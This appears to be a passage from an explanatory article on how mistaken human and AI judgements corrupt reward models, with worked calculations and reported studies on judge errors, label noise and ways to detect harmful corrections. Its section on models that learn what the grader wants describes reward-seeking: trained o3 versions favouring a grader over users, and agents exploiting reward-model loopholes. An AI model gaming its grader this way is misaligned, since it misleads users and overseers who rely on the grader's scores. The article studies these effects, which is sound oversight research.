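| Work under review | Right work the judges then rejected | Wrong work the judges then accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Database changes | 61% | 34% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Organising files | 50% | 18% |
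| Command-line tasks | 28% | 5% |
| Code repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 21% | 36% |

In four of the five rows, it was easier to make the judges reject correct work than accept wrong work. The code repairs may be an exception because passing tests are harder to dismiss. Across all five kinds of work, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 43% of the correct work it had previously accepted, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 10%. Even a reviewer's remark that began "I only skimmed this quickly" overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts.

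The two Claude judges usually found the right evidence, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. For example, one confirmed that an agent had copied all 200 customer records into a database, but failed the work anyway. Judges also invented faults. One task required three distinct, non-empty macros, which are recorded sequences of keystrokes. The judge confirmed that all three macros existed, but lowered the agent's score because two were not "meaningful", which the task had never required. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model trained to find bugs in code, also sometimes described bugs that did not exist.

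#### Telling a judge to ignore other opinions

Brown and colleagues added an instruction not to defer to any earlier verdict. With Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, this reduced the share of correct verdicts that were changed to wrong ones from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that were corrected from 30% to 12%. The note always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so it was true whenever that verdict was wrong. The instruction made the judge ignore both true and false notes more often.

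Whether to use such an instruction depends on how reliable the warnings are. It prevents 13 harmful changes for every 100 false notes that contradict the judge, and 18 helpful changes for every 100 true ones. At those rates, it improves accuracy only if more than

18 / (13 + 18) ≈ 58%

of contradicting notes are false. A developer who passes on notes from careful reviewers would probably do better without it. The calculation assumes that the rates stay the same when notes become more reliable, and they come from one judge. Some of the helpful changes were also luck. Across all four judges, only about a third came from a better investigation, while 29% came from simply adopting the expert's verdict.

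#### False alarms without a misleading note

AI judges also raise false alarms when nobody misleads them. Aggarwal and Hu tested their two judges on 94 coding tasks. Human annotators had approved the tests for these tasks, and nearly all leading coding systems had passed them. GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly flagged 18% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4%. GPT also caught slightly more of the tasks with known problems (94% against 89%), so part of the difference is that GPT is stricter. The four tasks that Claude flagged contained requirements missing from the description, such as an exact error message, so it is debatable whether those were false alarms.

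Zhang and colleagues had two people check 45 test requirements that AI systems had flagged as unstated. Both agreed with the AI about 33 of them. The audit counted a flagged requirement as an error only if the tests also rejected a repair.

### Models that revise their own answers

A model asked to check its own answer may treat the request as a sign that something is wrong. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse. Revision is riskiest when most answers are already right, as they were for the Llama model in the first section, which lost accuracy.

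The wording of the request may matter too. In another of Brown and colleagues' experiments, Sonnet 4.6 chose from a list of possible faults in work that had failed. When told in a note that the faults were present, it reported 46% or 65% of those it had previously left out, depending on the phrasing. When told to check for them, it reported 22% to 24%. Some of these extra faults may have been real, since the work had failed. But the difference suggests that asking a model to check whether work is right is safer than asking it to find the mistake.

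Rechecking negative verdicts does not reliably undo the harm. Brown and colleagues had the model re-examine its negative verdicts and overturn any that cited no specific fault, but harmful changes fell only from 18% to 16%. A verdict that cited an invented but specific fault would still stand.

Coding agents now get better feedback by writing tests and running them on their own repairs, but these tests are often too strict. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written tests on 82,579 repairs, counting a repair as correct if it passed the official tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of incorrect repairs but accepted only 50.2% of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.1% of incorrect repairs and accepted 76.5% of correct ones.

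These results give GPT-5.6 Sol a score of about 1.2 standard deviations on the first section's measure of ability, and Opus 4.8 about 1.4. GPT therefore has the higher catch rate because it is stricter. In one task, its test required an error message when a setting was empty, though neither the description nor the official tests did.

Suppose an agent's repairs are right 60% of the time, and it tests them as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Of the repairs that its tests reject,

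(0.60 × 0.498) / (0.60 × 0.498 + 0.40 × 0.886) ≈ 46%

are right. Lu and colleagues ran the tests on repairs collected from many agents, so they did not measure what an agent does after rejecting its own work. It might replace one right repair with another, which wastes effort but does no harm. The calculation also counts tests that failed to run properly as rejections.

### Fewer mistakes, or different ones

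None of these studies uses a reliable key to compare the false-alarm rates of people and automated overseers on the same outputs. Mathematics programs rejected 14% of right answers, and experts in Dong and colleagues' study of teaching videos objected to 10% of correct scores. These rates are close, but the tasks have little in common.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, came closer to a direct comparison of human and AI-assisted review. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Software engineers and AI agents supervised by a researcher then reviewed them separately. The engineers judged 249 of the tasks broken, compared with 200 in the AI-assisted review. The engineers were also more likely to say that tests would accept incomplete work. There was no answer key, so the extra 49 could be false alarms by the engineers or errors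 that the AI agents missed.

There is better evidence that automated overseers and people fail on different items. A person would easily see that 180 minutes is 3 hours, although Shi and colleagues found that people and language models tend to get the same questions wrong. People also object to problems that tests don't check for. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that software maintainers would reject many repairs that pass the tests. Aggarwal and Hu's results cast doubt on METR's assumption that maintainers would also reject every repair that fails.

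A grading program also repeats its mistakes, so it will reject every correct answer written in a form its rules do not cover. Grading the answer again will not help, but a single correction can fix the problem permanently. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a model failed all eight attempts. After they added one sentence to the task description stating what the tests required, it passed seven out of eight.

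## What wrong judgements do to a reward model

A developer who collects thousands of comparisons will train on some flipped labels, whether people or AI judges supplied them. The harm depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Scattered mistakes mainly lower the reward model's confidence. If many raters make the same mistake, the reward model learns it, and collecting more labels only increases the model's confidence.

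### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a number, its reward *r*, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)))

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718 to the power of *x*. The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ, so the formula shortens to σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The Elo formula for chess ratings is the same function in different units, where one unit of reward equals about 174 Elo points.

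During training, the network scores both answers in a pair, and a loss measures how badly the scores fit the label. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, give the standard version:

loss = −log σ(*r*<sub>chosen</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>)

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss, and each label pushes with a strength equal to the probability the model gave the opposite label. When the better answer leads by 2, a correct label pushes the lead up with a strength of 0.12, while a flipped label pushes it down with a strength of 0.88. One flipped label therefore cancels about seven correct ones, and the lead settles at 2 if 12% of the labels on such pairs are flipped.

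Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley-Terry formula from assumptions about raters. Each answer has a fixed true value, and each rater sees that value plus a personal bias and picks whichever answer looks better. The formula follows if the difference between the two biases varies randomly around zero, in a particular bell-shaped pattern, independently of the answers. These assumptions rule out a bias that most raters share. If raters generally like polished prose, training treats the polish as part of the answer's value.

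### Random flips

Suppose that careful raters would prefer A to B with probability *P*, and that random slips then flip a share *e* of all labels. A label can favour A because a judgement for A survived, or because a slip reversed a judgement for B:

observed preference = *P*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *P*)*e* = (1 − 2*e*)*P* + *e*

Subtracting one half from each side gives

observed preference − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*P* − ½)

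As long as *e* is below 50%, raters still choose the better answer more than half the time, but less often than careful raters would. The table shows this for a pair where careful raters would choose the better answer 90% of the time.

| Flip rate *e* | Observed preference for the better answer | Lead in reward that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
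| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Random flips also make the order harder to learn from limited data. For a close pair, establishing which answer is ahead takes about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels, where *e* is the flip rate. This is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. A developer who can collect the extra labels can compensate for random flips.

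Large leads shrink proportionally more than small ones. At a flip rate of 20%, the observed preference for an answer can't exceed 80%, so its lead can't exceed about 1.4, however bad the other answer is. A true lead of 4 shrinks to 1.3 and a true lead of 0.4 shrinks to 0.24, so the ratio between them falls from 10 to about 5.5. A dangerous answer can therefore end up with a score similar to that of a merely clumsy one.

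Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the rewards. Sun and colleagues point out that a developer who only picks the best of several answers just needs the reward model to rank them correctly. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the size of the differences in reward, because developers usually penalise the language model for drifting far from its starting point. If the differences are half as large, they count for half as much against the penalty, and the model changes less.

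Developers can restore the overall scale of the rewards. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play video games from comparisons of short clips and regularly rescaled the learned rewards to a fixed spread. But wrong judgements shrink the largest gaps between rewards proportionally more than the smaller ones, and rescaling does not undo that.

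### Errors that raters share

Suppose raters like correct answers but like polished ones even more, so that correctness adds 1.0 to an answer's reward and polish adds 1.5.

| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Polished** | 1.5 | 2.5 |

A plain right answer beats a polished wrong one with probability

σ(1.0 − 1.5) ≈ 0.38

so raters flip 62% of the labels on such pairs. The crowd workers in Wu and Aji's experiment, who tended to prefer long answers with serious errors to short correct ones, behaved roughly like this.

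More labels make the result worse. One rater picks the right answer 38% of the time, but a majority of 25 raters picks it about 10% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters less than 1%. A reward model trained on a few of these comparisons might rank the answers correctly by luck, but one trained on thousands will almost certainly score the polished wrong answer about 0.5 higher than the right one.

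The overall share of flipped labels does not reveal this problem. Suppose each pair contains one right and one wrong answer, and each answer has a 50% chance of being polished. Raters flip 8% of the labels when only the right answer is polished, 27% when the two are equally polished, and 62% when only the wrong answer is polished. The average is 31%. Random flips at that rate would leave every pair in the right order, but the raters' preference for polish reverses the quarter of pairs in which only the wrong answer is polished. New labels from the same raters would not reveal the error either, because a reward model that had learned their preferences exactly would predict those labels as well as any model could.

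Ibarz and colleagues found that consistent human preferences of this kind changed how trained agents played. In Pong and Breakout, the people comparing clips cared more about hitting the ball than scoring points. By that standard, the agent sometimes did best by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, people penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. The people's preferences reflected reasonable ideas about good play, but they differed from the goal the researchers were measuring.

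### From the reward model to the trained model

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-*n* selection, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose 80% of a model's answers to a question are right but plain, and the other 20% are wrong but polished. A reward model that has learned the raters' preference for polish gives the highest reward to a wrong answer whenever the *n* answers include one. The final answer is right only if all *n* are right, which has a probability of 0.8 to the power of *n*.

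A reward model trained on labels flipped at random, with enough of them to learn the order, picks a right answer whenever there is one. The table compares this with the effect of a preference for polished answers. In the last column, that preference is the same, but 5% of the answers are right and polished, 75% are right and plain, and 20% are still wrong and polished.

| Answers to choose from | Right after random flips | Right with a taste for polish | Same taste, some right answers polished |
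|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 41% | 50% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 17% | 44% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 3% | 57% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | about 0% | 96% |

Choosing among four answers should have made the model almost perfectly accurate, but the biased reward model cuts its accuracy by about half. The last column shows that this damage is not always permanent, because with 64 answers at least one is usually both right and polished, and that answer scores highest. The bias does the most harm where the model can rarely be right and polished at once, for example because an honest answer has to admit doubt.

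Reinforcement learning has a similar effect but changes the language model itself, which may learn to polish its right answers. If so, the bias does little harm on questions the model can answer. But when the model can't find the right answer, a polished wrong one still gets a reward of 1.5, more than the 1.0 it would get for a plainly stated right answer.

An agent can also learn to exploit flaws in a reward model that no rater intended. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of the nine games, the agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose sharply while the actual game score collapsed. Their normal method avoided this because it kept collecting comparisons of the agent's current behaviour, so new labels could penalise an exploit soon after it appeared. That remedy works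 only if the people comparing the clips recognise the exploit as bad, and raters who like polish would keep rewarding it.

### How many flips it takes to do damage

Researchers usually test a reward model's tolerance for wrong labels by flipping some on purpose. Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random in four public preference datasets, using models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped.

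With 30% of the judgements flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because random guessing is already right half the time. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 95% of it would mean 66.5%, and keeping 79% would mean about 55%, which is little better than guessing.

The flips came on top of any errors already in the original labels. When independent random errors combine, their factors (1 − 2*e*) multiply. If 20% of the labels were already wrong at random, flipping a random 30% of all labels would give 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which corresponds to a total error rate of 38%. The reward models may therefore have tolerated more noise than the researchers added.

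The experiment did confirm the effect on margins. As the flip rate rose, the models' predicted preferences moved towards 50%. On one dataset, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the model had been overconfident.

A more recent experiment with a newer model also found a gradual decline. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on comparisons graded from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They replaced some of the grades with random ones and tested the reward model on two benchmarks of paired answers. A random grade reverses the preference only three times in seven, so the share of reversed preferences is less than half the share of replaced grades.

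| Grades replaced | Preferences reversed, approximately | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

On RewardBench, accuracy had fallen by about four points when 11% of preferences were reversed. On RM-Bench, it began to fall when between 11% and 21% were reversed. The labels in the last row contain no information, because the remaining grades are ties or are correct by luck.

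On RewardBench, replacing 75% of the grades lowered accuracy from 73% to 55% on hard chat comparisons and from 94% to 87% on ordinary ones. The larger drop on hard comparisons would make sense if they start with small leads, but on RM-Bench accuracy fell by only about one point on hard pairs and by nine points on easy ones. Small differences between rows may be chance, since accuracy on reasoning questions was higher with 75% of the grades replaced (72%) than with 50% (62%).

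Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift noise, in which they moved each grade one step up or down at random. Despite its name, this noise does not represent a shared bias. It barely affected performance, even when they applied it to every label. One step can turn "slightly better" into a tie but not into "slightly worse", so the noise never reversed a preference. The result shows that reward models tolerate imprecise grades, but the experiment did not test the effect of raters who consistently favour the wrong answer.

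Sun and colleagues simulated more realistic mistakes. They treated an existing reward model's scores as correct and made errors more likely when two answers had similar scores, with overall error rates from 5% to 38%. They measured how good an answer each new reward model could pick from 500. Bradley-Terry models did best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At higher error rates, their performance fell more than that of a simpler kind of model, which learns from each answer separately whether it won or lost. People probably make more mistakes on close pairs, but those are the pairs where a mistake does the least harm.

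In their 2018 work on video games, Ibarz and colleagues found that their human annotators made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. Simulated mistakes at that rate had little effect in most games but did significant damage in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips contain none. The reward model can learn from only a few comparisons, so mistakes in those few do more harm.

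Counting misranked pairs can be misleading, because confusing two similar answers matters less than ranking a terrible answer first. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) found that training could make a model better at predicting weak preferences and worse at predicting strong ones. Its accuracy on test pairs rose, but the quality of the answers it wrote could fall. Training on graded preferences may reduce the most serious misrankings. Afsharrad and colleagues' method made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley-Terry training, and reduced the average margin by which the wrong answer outscored the right one from 3.8 to 0.5. Part of the drop in margin may only reflect smaller scores overall, because the two methods need not use the same scale.

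None of these experiments flipped labels in favour of the more polished answer, so their tolerance figures do not apply when raters share a preference for polish. Suppose 5% of pairs set a plain right answer against a polished wrong one, and raters choose the wrong answer in 62% of these pairs but make no mistakes on the rest. Only about 3% of all labels are then wrong, but the reward model can still learn to prefer the polished wrong answers.

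### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

A developer who knows the flip rate can build it into the training loss. The model's prediction then stands for the preference of careful raters, and the formula for random flips converts it into the preference that the labels should show:

loss = −log[(1 − 2*e*) σ(*r*<sub>chosen</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>) + *e*]

Ibarz and colleagues used this loss with *e* = 5%, because they assumed that annotators answered at random 10% of the time, and a random answer is wrong half the time.

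With enough labels and the right value of *e*, the correction restores the leads that random flips had shrunk. It also limits the influence of surprising labels. Suppose the reward model puts one answer ahead by 5 and a label favours the other. The ordinary loss pushes against the model's ranking with a strength of 0.99. With *e* = 5%, the corrected loss reduces this to 0.11, because the label is probably a mistake. This protects the model from flipped labels, but it slows learning when the model gives the wrong answer a large lead and the label is right.

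In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared such a correction with other remedies. Each label marked a single answer as good or bad, and the researchers flipped a random 20% of the training labels. The table shows how much of the variation in the unaltered test labels each reward model explained, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Corrected loss | SelectiveRM |
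|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.087 | 0.116 | 0.308 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.395 | 0.409 | 0.461 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.642 | 0.668 | 0.772 |

The correction helped only slightly. SelectiveRM, the researchers' own method, did better by comparing each label with the reward model's scores for similar answers and ignoring the labels that fit worst. In the experiments, the share of labels it ignored matched the estimated share of wrong labels. Even so, its score on HelpSteer fell from 0.376 with 5% of the labels flipped to 0.308 with 20% flipped.

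Pan and colleagues then used the reward models to train two language models and tested them with requests designed to make them misbehave. On one test, a Qwen model trained with the ordinary reward model gave safe responses 21.7% of the time, compared with 26.8% for one trained with SelectiveRM. On another test, the figures were 72.7% and 74.5%. This suggests that filtering labels can improve the final model, though an AI judge decided which responses were safe. The comparison did not include a language model trained with unflipped labels, so the results do not show the full effect of the flips.

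A correction for random flips can make matters worse when the flips depend on style. It estimates the careful raters' preference by taking the observed distance from 50% and dividing it by 1 − 2*e*. In the polish example, the average flip rate is 31%, so the correction divides by 0.38. For a plain right answer against a polished wrong one, the observed preference is 38%, about 12 points below one half. The correction turns this into 32 points below:

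0.50 − 0.12/0.38 ≈ 0.18

With the correction, the reward model assigns an 82% probability to the wrong answer being better in these pairs, compared with 62% under the uncorrected labels. The correction assumes that the majority judgement is right and that accidental errors have reduced the size of the majority, so it raises the probability of the answer the majority preferred.

Using the true flip rate for these pairs would fix the problem, because with *e* = 62% the factor 1 − 2*e* is negative and the correction reverses the order. But the developer would need a separate flip rate for each combination of styles, and estimating those rates requires pairs whose right answer is already known.

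Filtering can fail for the same reason. If raters call most polished wrong answers good, the labels on similar answers will agree, and the few correct labels will look like mistakes. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes correct labels are more consistent than wrong ones, and that it could fail when errors imitate a genuine pattern.

### Training on edits

Harmful corrections can enter training without anyone comparing two answers, because one edit can supply both a text to imitate and a preference pair in which the edited version wins. Suppose a model correctly writes "5 mg" and an editor changes it to "50 mg". Training the model to imitate the edited text makes every word of it more likely, including the wrong dose. The model would have written most of the other words anyway, so it mainly learns the error.

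A preference pair also pushes the model away from the original. In direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs without a separate reward model, the formula that Chittepu and colleagues give replaces an answer's reward with

β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π is the probability the model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability before this training, and β is a setting the developer chooses. The loss is otherwise the same as for a reward model. Since the two texts differ only in the dose, training mostly changes the probabilities of that number and the words after it.

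A small lead in reward can change the model's behaviour a lot. Suppose the model starts out 18 times as likely to write the right dose as the wrong one, and β is 0.1. Once training has given the edited text a lead of 0.5, the odds shift towards the wrong dose by a factor of exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The model is then about eight times as likely to write the wrong dose as the right one.

Correct outputs that the editor left alone produce no preference pairs, so nothing in the pairs counteracts this push. The reviewer in the first section repaired half of the wrong outputs and spoiled 5% of the right ones. If a developer made a preference pair from each of those changes, the share of flipped labels would depend on the model's accuracy.

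| Model accuracy | Repairs per 1,000 outputs | Harmful corrections per 1,000 outputs | Flipped labels among the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 | 35 | 19% |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 47% |
| 98% | 10 | 49 | 83% |

Once the reviewed model's accuracy passes about 91%, this reviewer's changes lower accuracy overall, and more than half of the pairs teach the reward model to prefer a worse answer. The reward model may still learn from the repairs if it can distinguish them from the harmful edits, for instance because the harmful ones all concern doses. It will then learn the reviewer's mistake about doses more firmly.

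Developers could add the unedited outputs to the training data as examples of good answers. That would help offset the harmful corrections, but it would also teach the model any errors the editor missed.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

In the best-of-*n* example, the language model writes its answers without regard to the reward model, which only selects among them. Reinforcement learning can produce a model that aims for the grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

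A model that sides with its grader does no harm as long as the grader is right. When the grader is wrong, the model may give the answer that will score well even if it could have given the correct one. Random mistakes give it little to exploit, because the correct answer still has the best chance of a high score. But if a grader predictably marks down the word "probably", the model can score higher by leaving it out when the evidence is uncertain. If an answer key contains a well-known misconception, the model can score higher by repeating it.

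The experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers themselves created the conflict between grader and user, and studied one training run. Developers also usually add safety training, which might weaken the tendency. But a model that behaved this way would be hard to catch with the same grader, because the grader would mark its wrong answers as right.

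## Detecting harmful corrections

Anyone looking for harmful corrections can start with the outputs that a reviewer flagged as wrong. How suspicious a flag should look depends on the model's accuracy, *a*. Of all outputs, a share *af* are right but flagged, and a share (1 − *a*)*d* are wrong and flagged. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged output was right is

*af* / (*af* + (1 − *a*)*d*)

Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, and the reviewer rejects 5% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones. About 61% of the outputs the reviewer rejects are then correct. The table shows the same reviewer with other models.

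| Model accuracy | Right outputs flagged per 1,000 | Wrong outputs flagged per 1,000 | Flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35 | 180 | 16% |
| 90% | 45 | 60 | 43% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 30 | 61% |
| 98% | 49 | 12 | 80% |

A developer could reasonably act on flags for the weakest model's outputs without checking them, but someone should check each flag for the two strongest models first. This takes fairly little work, because the reviewer flags only about 78 of the 95% model's 1,000 outputs. But checking flags won't catch the 20 wrong outputs that the reviewer accepted.

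### Gold items

To use the formula, a developer needs the reviewer's false-alarm and catch rates. Developers usually measure these rates by mixing gold items, whose correct verdicts they already know, into the reviewer's ordinary work. They can also estimate reliability from how often raters agree, but raters can agree on a mistake.

A test set of planted errors measures only the catch rate, so a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The set also needs correct outputs, including some that look wrong, because using only obviously correct ones would make the false-alarm rate look too low. The BlackBerry emissions figure, which only 21% of workers recognised as correct, would be a good item to include.

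Measuring a reviewer's error rates precisely takes many gold items. If a reviewer's true false-alarm rate is 5%, an estimate from 100 gold items with correct outputs has a margin of error of about four percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer spoils less than 1% of correct outputs, which is roughly the break-even rate for the 98% model in the first section, the reviewer would have to review about 300 such items without spoiling any. At five of these items among 100 outputs a day, that would take 60 working days. Pooling results from a whole team is faster, but the average can hide one reviewer who is responsible for most of the spoiled outputs.

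Somebody also has to produce the correct verdicts for the gold items. The blog post *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns against asking people to correct an AI judge's score, because they tend to stay close to the number they saw. Grading without the AI's score avoids this, but it is tiring, and people often change their criteria as they see more answers. When a normally reliable reviewer disagrees with a gold item, the developer should therefore check the gold verdict before blaming the reviewer.

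### Comparing the output before and after an edit

For edits, a more direct method is to show a third person the original and edited versions, unlabeled and in random order, and ask which is right, or whether both or neither are. The study of eye surgeons who edited AI drafts did not include this step.

To find out whether the review helped overall, the judge only has to compare the outputs the reviewer changed with their originals, since the rest are the same as before. Measuring the harmful-correction rate takes more work because its denominator includes correct outputs that the reviewer left alone, so someone has to check a sample of those too.

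Judges make mistakes of their own, which can make a reviewer look worse than they are. Suppose 75 of 100 edits repaired an answer and 25 spoiled one, and the judge picks the wrong version 20% of the time. The judge will then report 35 spoiled answers: 20 of the real ones and 15 repairs. If the developer knows the judge's error rate from gold items, the true share is easy to recover:

(0.35 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20) = 0.25

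This works only if the judge's mistakes are random. If an edit improves the prose but makes a dose wrong, a judge who likes good prose may approve it. Highlighting the differences between the two versions would make the changed dose easier to notice.

### Giving a reviewer the same item twice

Showing reviewers the same items twice can reveal how often they make random mistakes, without an answer key. If a reviewer gives a wrong yes-or-no verdict at random with probability *e*, two verdicts on the same item will differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). A reviewer with a 10% error rate will therefore contradict themselves on 18% of repeats. But a reviewer who misreads a rule will probably misread it the same way both times, so the repeats won't reveal the mistake.

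In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale for cases where the same person rated very similar items. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, the person's scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such pairs (20%). In 44 of those cases, the prompt and answer were identical. One person rated a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

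In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the share was higher, at 240 of 673 pairs (36%). This figure overstates the inconsistency, because four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in meaning and deserved different ratings. For the three pairs that meant the same thing, 17% of the ratings still differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

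Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 identical PRISM cases by likely cause. In 25, they thought the rater had no real opinion to report, as with the greeting. In 14, the rater seemed to have judged the answer by different standards each time. For example, one rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Only four cases looked like carelessness or confusion about the task. These explanations are unconfirmed, since nobody asked the raters.

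In PluriHarms, filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. The new verdicts are not necessarily better, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the link between consistency and strictness may be partly an artefact of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also found that traits such as age or politics hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer cannot screen for inconsistency in advance.

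### Asking for reasons

A second review can remove many false alarms, but it also dismisses some real errors. Suppose a second reviewer, with the same error rates as the first, independently checks the 78 outputs flagged at 95% accuracy. The second reviewer would clear 45 of the 47.5 false alarms, but also 12 of the 30 real errors. If both reviewers misunderstand the same rule, the second will clear fewer false alarms. If the first reviewer gives a written reason, the second can check that reason as well as the verdict.

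*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a video captioning process in which a second reviewer checks the corrections. An AI model drafts a caption, and a trained annotator writes a critique that explains what is wrong and how to fix it. The model revises the caption, and the reviewer checks both the critique and the result. Annotators earn a bonus if the reviewer finds no errors, and reviewers earn one for valid corrections. Annotators can appeal, which matters because the reviewers' bonus could otherwise encourage them to find fault with correct work.

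Cen and colleagues measured the value of the second check by training models on critiques of different quality and testing how often each model scored the corrected caption above the draft. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Critiques used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the second check | 89.8% |
| Without the second check | 73.1% |
| Second check, but the suggested fix removed | 67.2% |
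| Second check, but a needed correction left out | 56.6% |
| Second check, but a false correction put in | 47.1% |

The second check raised accuracy by almost 17 points. False corrections lowered accuracy more than missing ones did, and left the model slightly worse than guessing. This comparison is not exact, because a false correction may have changed the critique more than an omission did. The test captions also came from the process with the second check, which may favour the model trained on critiques from that process.

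The process is expensive because the researchers used six exams to select about 3% of more than 600 applicants, then trained the people they chose for a month. Most captions needed no specialist knowledge beyond film terms, so a similar system for medical or legal work could cost much more.

#### Mistakes and real disagreement

Reasons can also help separate mistakes from legitimate differences of opinion. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *VariErr NLI*, using a language task in which annotators decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and gave a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they read everyone's reasons, including their own, without names attached and judged whether each made sense for its label.

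Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own reason for it. Otherwise, the label counts as legitimate, even if other people chose a different one. By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. The legitimate labels still averaged 1.5 per item, which means that much of the disagreement remained.

One item pairs a statement that newspaper inserts might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" with a statement that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because 5 cents is not $5. On the second reading, the annotator rejected that reason, presumably after seeing a colleague point out that the text gives only the lowest price. Two of the other three annotators accepted the original reason, but the label still counted as an error because its author had withdrawn it.

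The example also shows a weakness of the method. People can withdraw a good reason because a colleague's sounds better, or stand by a bad one because they still misunderstand the rule. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same two rounds to estimate how difficult each item is and how the annotators differ, so its results depend less on any single change of mind. Each of the four annotators spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or 20 minutes per item combined.

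A developer could classify edits by asking editors to revisit their reason for each change and asking colleagues whether they accept it. If the editor withdraws the reason, the change was probably a slip. If the editor stands by it and colleagues accept it, both versions may be defensible. If colleagues reject it, someone should look up the facts.

### Settling the fact

Running the code or finding the original document settles some disputes. For the BlackBerry table, looking up the reporting rules would have been enough. These checks take time, so it makes sense to save them for flagged outputs and for edits that change a number, a name or a conclusion.

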